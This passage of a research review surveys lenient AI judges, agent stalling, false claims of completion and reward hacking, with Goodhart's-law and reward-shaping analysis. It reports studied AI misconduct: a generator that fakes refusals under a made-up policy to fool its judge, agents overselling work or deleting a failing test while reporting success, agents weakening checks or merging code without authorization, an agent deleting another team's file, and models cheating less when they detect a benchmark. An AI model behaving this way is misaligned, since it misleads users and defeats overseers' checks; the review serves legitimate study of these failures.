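Advani also reports that judges reached only 0.54 on AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps. This is weak evidence that they misjudge whether a task is complete, because the score measures how well they separate failed runs that claimed success from failed runs that admitted failure. A judge that was always right about completion would answer no for every run and score 0.5.

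False success made up 45 percent of failures in tau2-bench's airline tasks and 47 percent in retail, but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. An independent check may discourage false claims, but telecom is the only area with such a check, and it differs from the other two in other ways.

### Training against a judge that reasons

Training a generator against a judge tests the judge harder than having it score a fixed set of responses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that give a score immediately with judges that reason first. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, set the standard of quality by scoring responses to a wide range of requests. The smaller judges learned to reproduce its scores, and generators then trained against those judges.

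Generators trained against the judges that did not reason soon earned nearly the maximum score from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this but did not prevent it. When the judges reasoned, the generators' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, which looked like success.

When asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, one generator refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It inserted a marker to suggest that the response had ended, added a note praising the refusal as correct and clear, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. All 100 of its responses that the researchers inspected followed this strategy. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, kept rewarding the strategy even after its instructions were rewritten to warn against it. This 8-billion-parameter generator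 also scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

The judge had both the request and the response, which are enough for a person to see at once that there is no essay. Reasoning made the judge harder to fool, and training then produced a deception strong enough to fool better models too.

Ordinary testing would not have predicted these results. On a fixed set of responses, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect). Yet training against the larger judge led to much lower scores from gpt-oss-120b.

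### Judges that can look for themselves

When a judge lacks evidence, one option is to let it collect more. This is attractive for agents that operate a computer or phone, because screenshots leave a lot out. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorts judges' errors into types, and only some come from missing evidence. Judges miss changes that never show on the screen, such as a deleted database entry, but they also approve half-finished tasks and overlook conditions such as "cheapest" even when the screenshots show the problem.

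In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that can send a second model to inspect the computer after the agent has finished. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, as the judge, asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. A small model trained for the job looked for a slide without notes, found one and stopped.

Across three sets of tasks, GPT-5.4 without this training agreed with the true outcome 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 69.6 percent for an untrained model with 4 billion parameters. Training raised the small model to 74.1 percent. Size still made some difference, since untrained models with 2 and 1 billion parameters agreed only 62.2 and 50.5 percent of the time. Above that size, training a model on what to check mattered more than its general ability.

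A judge can also find the right evidence and then disregard it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that had to decide whether an agent had moved customer data into a new database. The judge counted the rows, checked the identifiers, looked up individual records and found everything in order. But its prompt contained a claim that an expert had verified that the agent failed. The judge wrote that the database strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and answered that the agent had not moved the data.

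### Where the two explanations part

A judge may approve useless work because it can't see the evidence of a fault or because it fails to use that evidence. Its approval rate can't distinguish these explanations, but they differ in how well any judge could do with the same information. The reply-only judge in Mohammadi's tests could not detect any faults that left the reply unchanged, and a better model would not have helped. In Advani's data, the word-counting classifier did much better than the judges, so the judges were failing to use information they had.

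In Park and Choi's experiment, the number of sign-ups was a fixed function of four properties of the pages, all of which the judge could work out from the files. With the simulator's formula, it could have predicted every result. It lacked knowledge of how visitors respond, and a model could acquire some of that by learning from the results of earlier edits, much as Advani's classifier learned from labelled runs. The experiment therefore doesn't fit neatly with Park and Choi's conclusion that the problem was the judge's access to the world, or with the alternative that it was the judge's quality. Real visitors also respond to things that no file contains, so on a real site even a very knowledgeable judge would sometimes need the sign-up count.

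Whether a stronger judge notices therefore depends on how the agent stalls. The judge has a fair chance of noticing when an agent restates its conclusions or repeats a command, because the repetition is visible in the transcript. If the agent instead keeps making new, reasonable changes that have no effect, the judge needs either the measured result or experience of how similar changes turned out.

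## How often do working agents run without progress?

There is no reliable figure for how often agents stall in ordinary use, or for how often a lenient judge is to blame. Park and Choi describe a single case, a web service where the judge passed all 57 cycles it reviewed even though they produced no results. The available figures count four narrower things, any of which can occur without the others: code loops that aren't guaranteed to end, repeated actions, repeated thoughts, and false claims of completion.

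### Loops that the code doesn't limit

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 agent projects written in the programming language Python and published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their scanner, IAL-Scan, reads the code without running the agents. It reports a loop that meets three conditions:

- A model's output, a tool's result or an error can send the program round again.
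- Each pass makes a costly call, such as one to a language model, or adds to the stored text.
- No firm limit, such as a maximum number of turns or a timeout, covers the whole loop.

In one project, the program keeps calling a model as long as each reply contains a tool call. Every web search adds two messages to the history sent back to the model. The model will normally stop calling tools at some point, but nothing forces it to, so the scanner doesn't count this exit as a limit. A limit can also be in the wrong place, since a cap on the turns within one agent call doesn't stop an outer loop from making new calls.

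The scan produced 340 candidates, and a language model filtered them down to 74. Hou and colleagues checked those by hand and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, or 0.7 percent of those scanned. The most common pattern was unlimited retries after an error or a rejection, with 17 cases. Another 16 involved repeated tool calls, and 14 involved agents that could keep talking to each other indefinitely.

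The scan probably missed some loops. When Hou and colleagues ran two other detection methods on the 264 projects that contained candidates, they found seven more real cases. They did not look for misses in the other 6,285 projects.

Even a complete count would not give the rate of stalled runs. A confirmed loop could run forever, but it may never have done so, and the scan has no data on how often anyone runs these projects. The scan also doesn't count an agent that wastes all 50 of its permitted turns, because its loop has a limit. Hou and colleagues exclude "purely semantic no-progress behavior" that code analysis can't reveal, and most stalling is of that kind.

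### Repeated actions and repeated thoughts

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports figures for repetition from a test run jointly by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) led the cybersecurity part, in which two unnamed open-source models, E and F, attempted hacking puzzles. To solve a puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. Forty professional-level puzzles came from a set called Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The models had ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

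Simple programs then searched the records for two patterns. An action counted as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with identical inputs at least three turns in a row. Reasoning counted as stagnant if two consecutive thoughts were more than 75 percent similar.

| Share of attempts with | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive action | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Stagnant reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |

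The measure, called Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct units two texts share by the number that appear in either. If the units are words, two thoughts of 20 distinct words each must share at least 18 to pass the threshold.

Stagnant reasoning and repetitive action often occur separately. At least 26 percent of model E's attempts contained stagnant reasoning but no repetitive action, and at least 9 percent of model F's contained repetitive action but no stagnant reasoning. A developer who checked only for repeated commands would miss much of model E's stagnant reasoning.

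Exact matching also produces both false positives and false negatives. In one example of repetitive action, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a running program three times. If the program was a maze, three moves north may have been progress. In an example of stagnant reasoning, an agent trying to give up said so in the same words on turns 71 and 72, complaining that the system did not respond to its tool calls. But an agent that tries the same hopeless idea with slightly different inputs each time would not count as repeating an action.

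Long runs were often unproductive. Failed attempts averaged 133 messages, compared with 28 for successful ones. Model E used up all its tokens in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, and doubling its token limit made almost no difference to its success rate. Model F gave up more often, in about 40 percent of its failures. Model E still solved somewhat more puzzles than model F, so the model that repeats itself more isn't necessarily the weaker one.

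Variety doesn't guarantee progress either. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 increased the number of distinct tool messages on Intercode by about 142 percent, but the model's average score fell by 39 percent.

Faults in the test setup may also have caused some of the wasted effort. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or unavailable services in 40 percent of model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13 percent of model E's. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong name for a file. Since only two models attempted these puzzles, and the puzzles were hard, the percentages don't apply to agents doing everyday work.

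### A definition that includes progress

The mechanical tests detect repetition, whether or not the agent is getting anywhere. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, build progress into their definition of a step loop. They compare two neighbouring stretches of a run, each *k* steps long:

A = (step t − k, …, step t − 1)

B = (step t, …, step t + k − 1)

A run contains a step loop if one stretch of steps repeats the meaning of an earlier stretch "with no observable progress". A language model decides this by comparing the purpose, action, reasoning and tool result of each step in the later stretch with those of the matching step in the earlier one.

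Suppose an agent searches the web, opens a page, searches again in different words and opens the same page. With *k* = 2, this is a step loop, but the three-in-a-row test would miss it because no two neighbouring actions are the same. Conversely, if every move north takes the player in the maze to a new room, the actions are identical but the results differ, so there is no step loop.

Bi and colleagues distinguish this failure from termination misses, where the agent continues after giving its final answer, and premature terminations, where it stops before the task is complete.

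The definition only works with a judge that can recognize progress. It is also slow to apply, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of stretches that might be loops. In a trial on 20 runs, the check for step loops took about 85 seconds per run, longer than the check for any other type of failure. The full diagnostic system, AgentScope, identified the right type of failure in 42 to 46 percent of the researchers' own test cases, so it would give only a rough estimate of how common step loops are.

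Those test cases can't tell us how often working agents run without progress either. Bi and colleagues made them by inserting failures into 303 successful runs, using roughly equal numbers of each type of failure, so the share of step loops reflects how they built the collection.

They also discuss a loop that arose naturally, in a run from an older collection. A web-browsing agent kept clicking on the same page and seeing the same view. The supervising model noticed, recorded that the agent was in a loop and gave it more precise instructions, but the agent went on clicking. This supervisor was not lenient. It recognized the stall and still could not end it. (The run finally stopped because a content filter blocked one of the supervisor's own calls.)

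### False claims of completion

An agent can also stop working and report a success that it hasn't achieved. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for this in about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Zhang's own research group, Transluce. Zhang defines overselling as presenting work as more complete or better checked than the session record suggests. A case is severe if it is blatant and persistent, shows malicious intent, or has serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

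A language model applied these definitions to each session. It found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of 3,627 Transluce sessions, or about 1.1 percent overall. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agents and for what. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

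In one session, the agent had to update a set of tests and deleted one that it could not get to work. It mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, but its summary to the user listed the tests as converted, with a green tick. Most of the work was real, including 16 converted tests in one file, so the agent had made progress but overstated it.

These percentages are much lower than the 36 percent of failed runs in which Advani found false claims of success, but the two studies count different things. Advani looked only at failed runs, counted every false claim and knew from a database what had happened. Zhang counted only severe cases, among all sessions, and had only the session record, so a false claim that nothing in the record contradicts would not be counted. Zhang's team also took particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases, which may have made the judge miss some real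 ones.

### Where a lenient judge comes in

Most of the loops in Hou and colleagues' scan keep running for reasons other than a lenient judge. In many of them, the model itself decides whether to continue, and no judge is involved. Where something does check the work, the usual danger is that it keeps rejecting the work and the loop repeats. One planning program asks a model for a plan and starts again if the plan is unreadable or fails a check, with no limit on the number of attempts. A judge that approved everything would end this loop at the first readable plan, perhaps a bad one. Leniency keeps a loop running only if the program is set to continue after approval.

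The agents in the hacking puzzles also repeated actions and thoughts without a lenient judge, since nothing approved their individual steps. The figures are still relevant because they suggest how much repetition a judge might have to reject.

False completion is the failure most closely tied to leniency, since a false claim does its damage when somebody accepts it. In a coding session, that may be the user, a colleague or a second model that reviews the changes. But agents sometimes avoid the judge altogether. Zhang found severe cases of what the study calls monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens checks on its work without permission, in 1.9 percent of SWE-chat sessions. A stricter reviewer would not have stopped the agents that merged code into the main version without authorization or claimed an approval that the reviewing agent had never given.

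### What the December 2026 figures measure

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) was one of several articles in December to report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than others. The comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of 17 benchmarks that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched that month. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

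*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The table combines results from the tracker with some from a Ukrainian news story, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

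| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This benchmark does not measure stalling. An agent that repeated the same steps until its budget ran out, without breaking any rule, would count as a run without cheating. The tracker's closest measure is a separate benchmark for excessive token generation, which InternetUA mentions. That also differs from stalling, since a hard problem can need a long answer and an agent can repeat a useless command in very few words.

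The low cheating rates may also depend on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports quick experiments with Claude Fable 5.2 and calls them very tentative. In one environment that tempts a model to cheat, the model took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. Earlier in the year, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it.

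peralice also came close to approving false claims. An automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but the model's explanations seemed so honest that peralice first suspected a fault in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference affected what the solutions did.

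## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the usual explanation for reward hacking. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's law can apply to a judge that approves everything if the measure is the number of approved steps, which can be a good measure for a while. It does not apply if the measure is the judge's verdict, which was never a good measure and so could not stop being one. The distinction matters because a developer can benefit from a measure that works at first by stopping in time.

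### Four ways a step count can mislead

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four variants, and all four can affect a count of approved steps.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Suppose the approved steps in a run are useful steps plus padding, and the two vary independently and roughly normally, with variances of 4 and 12. Useful steps then account for a quarter of the variance, so a run with eight more approved steps than average is expected to have two more useful steps and six more padding steps. Longer runs are still better on average, but by less than the difference in approved steps. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in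 the theory of agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for the noise.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a proxy outside the range in which it tracked the goal. If an untrained generator writes solutions of five to twelve steps, the longer ones may be more complete, but that is weak evidence about solutions with fifty steps.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. A thorough generator may write more steps and also make fewer mistakes. Rewarding each step increases the number of steps without making the generator more thorough. Splitting eight steps into 24 is an extreme case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades.

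Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goal. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant model such cases by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's original goal. Training with step scores literally adds approved steps to what the generator is trained to maximize.

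The variants often occur together, but regressional Goodhart alone cannot explain the training collapses described earlier. Under its usual assumptions, the goal keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly, so a fall in accuracy must involve at least one other variant.

### Two judges under a formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a stricter test that doesn't mention correlation. A policy is a way of behaving, such as "solve the problem and stop". A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

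proxy value of A < proxy value of B, and true value of A > true value of B

One of their examples is a robot that can clean three equally important rooms. If it earns a reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. If it earns equal rewards for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms earns more reward than a choice that is actually better.

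A reward for each approved step fails this test. In the earlier example, finishing at step 8 earns 0.8 in approvals, while stalling for all 50 steps earns 5.0. The proxy remains hackable even with a bonus for finishing. If the bonus is 5, a generator that always finishes at step 8 earns 5.8. One that waits until step 50 and then succeeds 90 percent of the time earns 9.5 on average, even though it completes fewer tasks.

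A reward given once per approved answer is unhackable if the judge accepts 98 percent of answers whatever the generator does. Every policy then has a proxy value of 0.98, so the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues call a reward "trivial" if it gives all policies the same value. They note that such a reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward, and that this is "relatively uninteresting". The approve-all judge is safe in this sense only because its reward gives the generator no incentive to choose one policy over another.

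In the setting that Skalse and colleagues use, rewards continue forever, so a constant reward gives every policy the same total and is trivial. A step score gives 0.1 per step until the task is finished and nothing afterward, so it isn't constant, and their main theorem applies. Over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order. A step count and a measure of task completion rank some policies differently, so they are hackable.

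Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding a constant to the true reward leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so a judge that gives every answer two extra points is lenient but still useful. If it instead gives two extra points for every step, the total depends on length and the ranking changes.

A judge with a J of zero is not necessarily trivial, however. Consider a judge that responds to tone:

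| Answer | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Good, confident | 100% |
| Good, plain | 96% |
| Bad, confident | 100% |
| Bad, plain | 96% |

On a test with equal numbers of good and bad answers, this judge accepts 98 percent of each, so J is zero. Yet a generator gets more reward by writing only bad, confident answers than by writing only good, plain ones. The proxy is therefore hackable even though its verdicts on the test carry no information about quality. Such a judge is unhackable only if it accepts everything the generator could learn to write at the same rate.

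Skalse and colleagues caution that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even if training would never find that change.

### Was there a correlation to break?

By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, this arguably isn't Goodhart's law, because an approve-all judge's verdicts have no relationship with quality before training starts, so optimization has none to destroy. On this view, the judge is broken, and the remedy is to replace it rather than optimize against it less.

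But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses another definition, based on what happens to the average value of the goal as one selects for ever higher values of the proxy. The effect is weak if this average stays below the goal's maximum, and strong if it falls to the goal's minimum. Selecting for approval by an approve-all judge doesn't change average quality, which fits the weak case. Selecting for the highest step counts fits the strong case if only runs that never finish reach those counts.

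They also describe a benign case, in which the correlation vanishes but the goal keeps rising. If the goal and the error in the proxy are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 3 and 1, the correlation approaches zero among the highest proxy scores, but the goal still rises by about three-quarters of a point for each further point on the proxy.

Optimizing a proxy can also do harm when the proxy was never correlated with the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run for a model that reasons about legal questions. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the proxy reward climbed while its correlation with the true reward stayed near zero and often dipped below it. On 320 new examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its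 answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. This resembles the judge that responds to tone, although the dips below zero mean that the proxy may sometimes have been misleading rather than just uninformative.

The best argument for applying Goodhart's law is that the proxy is activity, not the verdict. Early in a task, more steps usually mean more progress. If a problem takes eight steps, a run with six correct steps is closer to a solution than one with three. After the eighth step, more steps no longer mean more progress. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime, a form of extremal Goodhart. Park and Choi's agent fits this pattern, since its early edits brought sign-ups but many of its later ones did not. In the joint government tests, failed attempts at hacking puzzles were much longer than successful ones, so high activity was, if anything,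 a sign of failure.

The reply works for judges that reward each step and for loops that measure their own activity, but not for the verdict itself. Because the judge approves every step, counting approved steps gives the same information about progress as counting all steps without a judge.

### What the over-optimization experiments add

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how an initially useful proxy fails. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, either by training the language model or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-*n*).

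To measure the amount of optimization, they used the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With *d* as its square root, the gain in true quality from best-of-*n* followed

gain = d(α − βd)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks when *d* is 2.5 and falls to zero when *d* reaches 5. The researchers fitted this formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

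An approve-all judge would not produce this hump. If every answer gets the same score, choosing the best of *n* means choosing at random, so true quality stays flat however large *n* is. Something similar happened in the experiments with proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. They did little better than chance, and optimizing against them gained almost nothing.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, turned this dependence on data into a formula. In their model, the average gain can't exceed

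σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. More optimization helps only until K reaches the second term, and after that the judge's information sets the limit. The ceiling is zero when there are no comparisons, and also when the judge approves everything, because every comparison is then a tie. The ceiling rises slowly with M. With p equal to 1, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises it by less than 40 percent. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of quality, a law of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

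Retraining the proxy on fresh feedback helps too, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with each round. It also describes similar declines in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Goodhart effects are common but far from universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimized imperfect proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The effect was milder for learners that discounted later rewards heavily. Under the discounted stalling inequality, such learners also have less incentive to stall.

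Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point, determined by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. When the path reaches a face, it must turn to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In a reasoning task, the limit might be the number of useful steps available. Once a generator has used them all, it can increase its step count only by padding.

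This leads to a rule for ending training early. The developer estimates the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when the proxy's rate of improvement falls below the sine of that angle times its full rate. If the angle is at most 30 degrees, training stops when the rate has halved. The rule prevented a Goodhart drop in every experiment, but it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a reliable bound on the proxy's error. A trivial reward has no direction, so there is no angle to estimate, and stopping early would not help because there would be no improvement to preserve.

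### Scores can rise without any training

Reward hacking can happen without changing a model's weights, as in best-of-*n*, which only chooses among finished answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under common conditions, true quality can change in four ways as this selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Their analysis assumes that no two answers get the same score, so it doesn't cover a judge that scores all answers the same.

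Hacking can also develop within a conversation. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a language model revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. In each round, one copy of the model acted as judge, scoring the draft from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and another copy rewrote the essay. Human readers then rated the drafts using the same criteria as the judge.

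With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. Pan and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to score each draft without seeing the earlier conversation, and those scores stayed close to the readers' scores. The inflated scores therefore came from the model taking part in the revision, not from a general tendency to overrate such essays.

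The gap between the judge's scores and human scores depended most on whether the judge and the writer saw the same history. When both saw the same number of earlier rounds, the scores diverged, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 showed less of the effect, and human scores for its writing rose again in later rounds.

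These are old models and a small set of essays, but later work has found related failures. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models feedback from incorrect tests and found that even the latest models often changed correct programs to match it. Wahi reports a system that rewrote its own prompt to get more of its explanations past a judge. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the same kind of failure, in which the new prompt made every explanation start with a standard preamble full of terms the judge favored.

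All of these judges preferred some outputs to others, which pushed the system toward the outputs they scored highly. A judge that gives every draft the same mark can't do this, although it can still let a loop run too long or end it too soon. *ATLAS* (2026) found that when a similar refinement loop stops on approval, the judge often accepts the first draft, and most questions get no revision. Pan and colleagues' loop always ran for five rounds, which gave the scores time to drift.

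### Is it a problem of institutional design?

Reward hacking can also be seen as a failure of institutions. On this view, a generator that wins approval without making progress has found the best response to its reward, so it isn't cheating. Instead, this view blames the decision to treat one fallible judge as the final authority. Courts manage a similar problem with appeals, higher judges, random checks and records of past cases. AI training could do the same, and could also reward each judge for accurately predicting whether a higher judge will uphold its verdict.

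Appeals would help when a task is impossible or the judge wrongly rejects good work, because the generator could report the problem instead of looking for a way to cheat. But nobody inside the loop has a reason to appeal a false approval. It harms the user, who may not know about it.

Random audits are more promising. In the earlier example, stalling receives a reward of 5.0 and finishing receives 1.8. If an audit always recognizes a stalled run and cancels its reward, it must cover more than 64 percent of runs to make finishing the better choice. If it also imposes a penalty of 50, covering about 6 percent is enough. A less accurate auditor, which flags 60 percent of stalled runs and 20 percent of finished ones, would need to check about 14 percent. But if the auditor flags both at the same rate, stalling stays ahead however large the penalty is. Audits therefore reduce the number of runs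 a good judge has to check, but they can't replace the judge.

Rewarding judges for accurate predictions has the same weakness. A common method penalizes the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If two judges approve everything, each can predict with certainty that the other will agree, and both get a perfect score. Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and the fourteen judges in Jain and colleagues' study often made the same ones.

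The institutional view is right that a generator's incentives depend on the whole arrangement and a developer can often improve them without building a better model. But some part of the arrangement must be able to distinguish progress from activity, as the judge with the sign-up count could in Park and Choi's experiment.

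## Can a reward pay for progress instead of activity?

Giving a reward for each approved step rewards activity, because the amount is the same whether or not the step brings the run closer to success. The natural fix is to reward the change in how close the run is to success. Researchers call this potential-based shaping, and the basic mathematics dates from 1999.

### Paying for the difference

Let Φ (the Greek letter phi) be an estimate of how close a state is to success. In a reasoning task, the state is the problem plus everything the generator has written so far, and Φ could be the chance of reaching the right answer from there. Each step then earns

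γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 1 and a run whose estimate goes 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9. The first step sets up a useful equation, the second restates it and the third solves it.

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Pay for the level of Φ | Pay for the change in Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Restates it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
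| Solves it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 1.9 | 0.7 |

Twenty more restatements would add 10 to the first total and nothing to the second. In the second total, the middle values cancel (the sum "telescopes"), leaving only the last estimate minus the first (0.9 − 0.2). A run that ends where it started therefore earns nothing, and splitting one step into three doesn't change the total. Under this reward, the bicycle that rode in circles would have lost on each return leg exactly what it gained on the way out.

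If an approve-all judge supplies Φ, the estimate never changes and every step receives a reward of zero. With γ at 0.99 and a constant Φ of 0.98, each step would instead receive about −0.01. Such a judge can no longer encourage stalling, but it can't encourage progress either.

Φ can also be a measurement, such as the number of sign-ups. In the run that Park and Choi describe, the agent's six edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 and then lowered them to 91. If the reward were the change in sign-ups, the edits would have received 14, 48, 9, −6, −1 and −6.

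### The theorem and the final state

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a reward of this form to the original one never changes which policy is best, whatever Φ is. They also proved a converse, that without assumptions about the environment, any other added reward can make a worse policy score highest. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the converse still holds when the designer knows certain things about how the environment responds to actions.

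The guarantee depends on what happens when a run ends. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, gives a definition that makes an exception for one state when γ = 1. In the original paper, that is the state a run enters once it is over. In practice, Φ must be zero after the end, whether the answer was right or wrong. Ending the run in the table then gives a shaping reward of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, which brings its total shaping reward to −0.2. Every other run on that problem has the same total, regardless of length, so shaping can't affect which run is best.

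If the developer leaves out that last reward, the guarantee no longer holds and the run keeps its 0.7. A generator that raises the estimate to 0.9 with a persuasive wrong argument also gets 0.7, while one that says it is stuck, with the estimate at 0.3, gets only 0.1.

Following the theorem exactly has a drawback, though. Training usually credits a step with all the rewards from that step onwards. With Φ at zero after the end, shaping adds −Φ(current state) to that credit, an amount fixed before the generator chooses what to write. This can make learning less noisy, but on average it pushes the generator in the same direction as the outcome reward alone. The methods researchers have built for language models all depart from the theorem somewhere, so the evidence for their safety has to come from experiments.

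### Clip and Delta

The clipping rule of Gao and colleagues, which gives most steps zero and bad steps a negative reward, had a companion that they called Delta. It subtracts neighbouring step scores in the opposite order from shaping:

step reward = score of this step − score of the next step

The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the outcome reward. Suppose a solution has five steps and the first four score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Their rewards are −0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0.9. A step's own reward is lower when the next step is better, but adding up these rewards from each step onwards gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, which are the steps' own scores. Delta therefore rewards the quality of each step, and padding later in the solution can't increase the credit for earlier steps.

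A restatement can still score higher than a difficult step, so the outcome reward has to make up the difference. In these experiments, a correct answer counted five times as much as a full step score. A restatement that scores 0.17 more than the difficult step therefore raises the expected total reward only if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than 3.4 percentage points.

The table gives the share of MATH problems that Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct solved after each kind of training.

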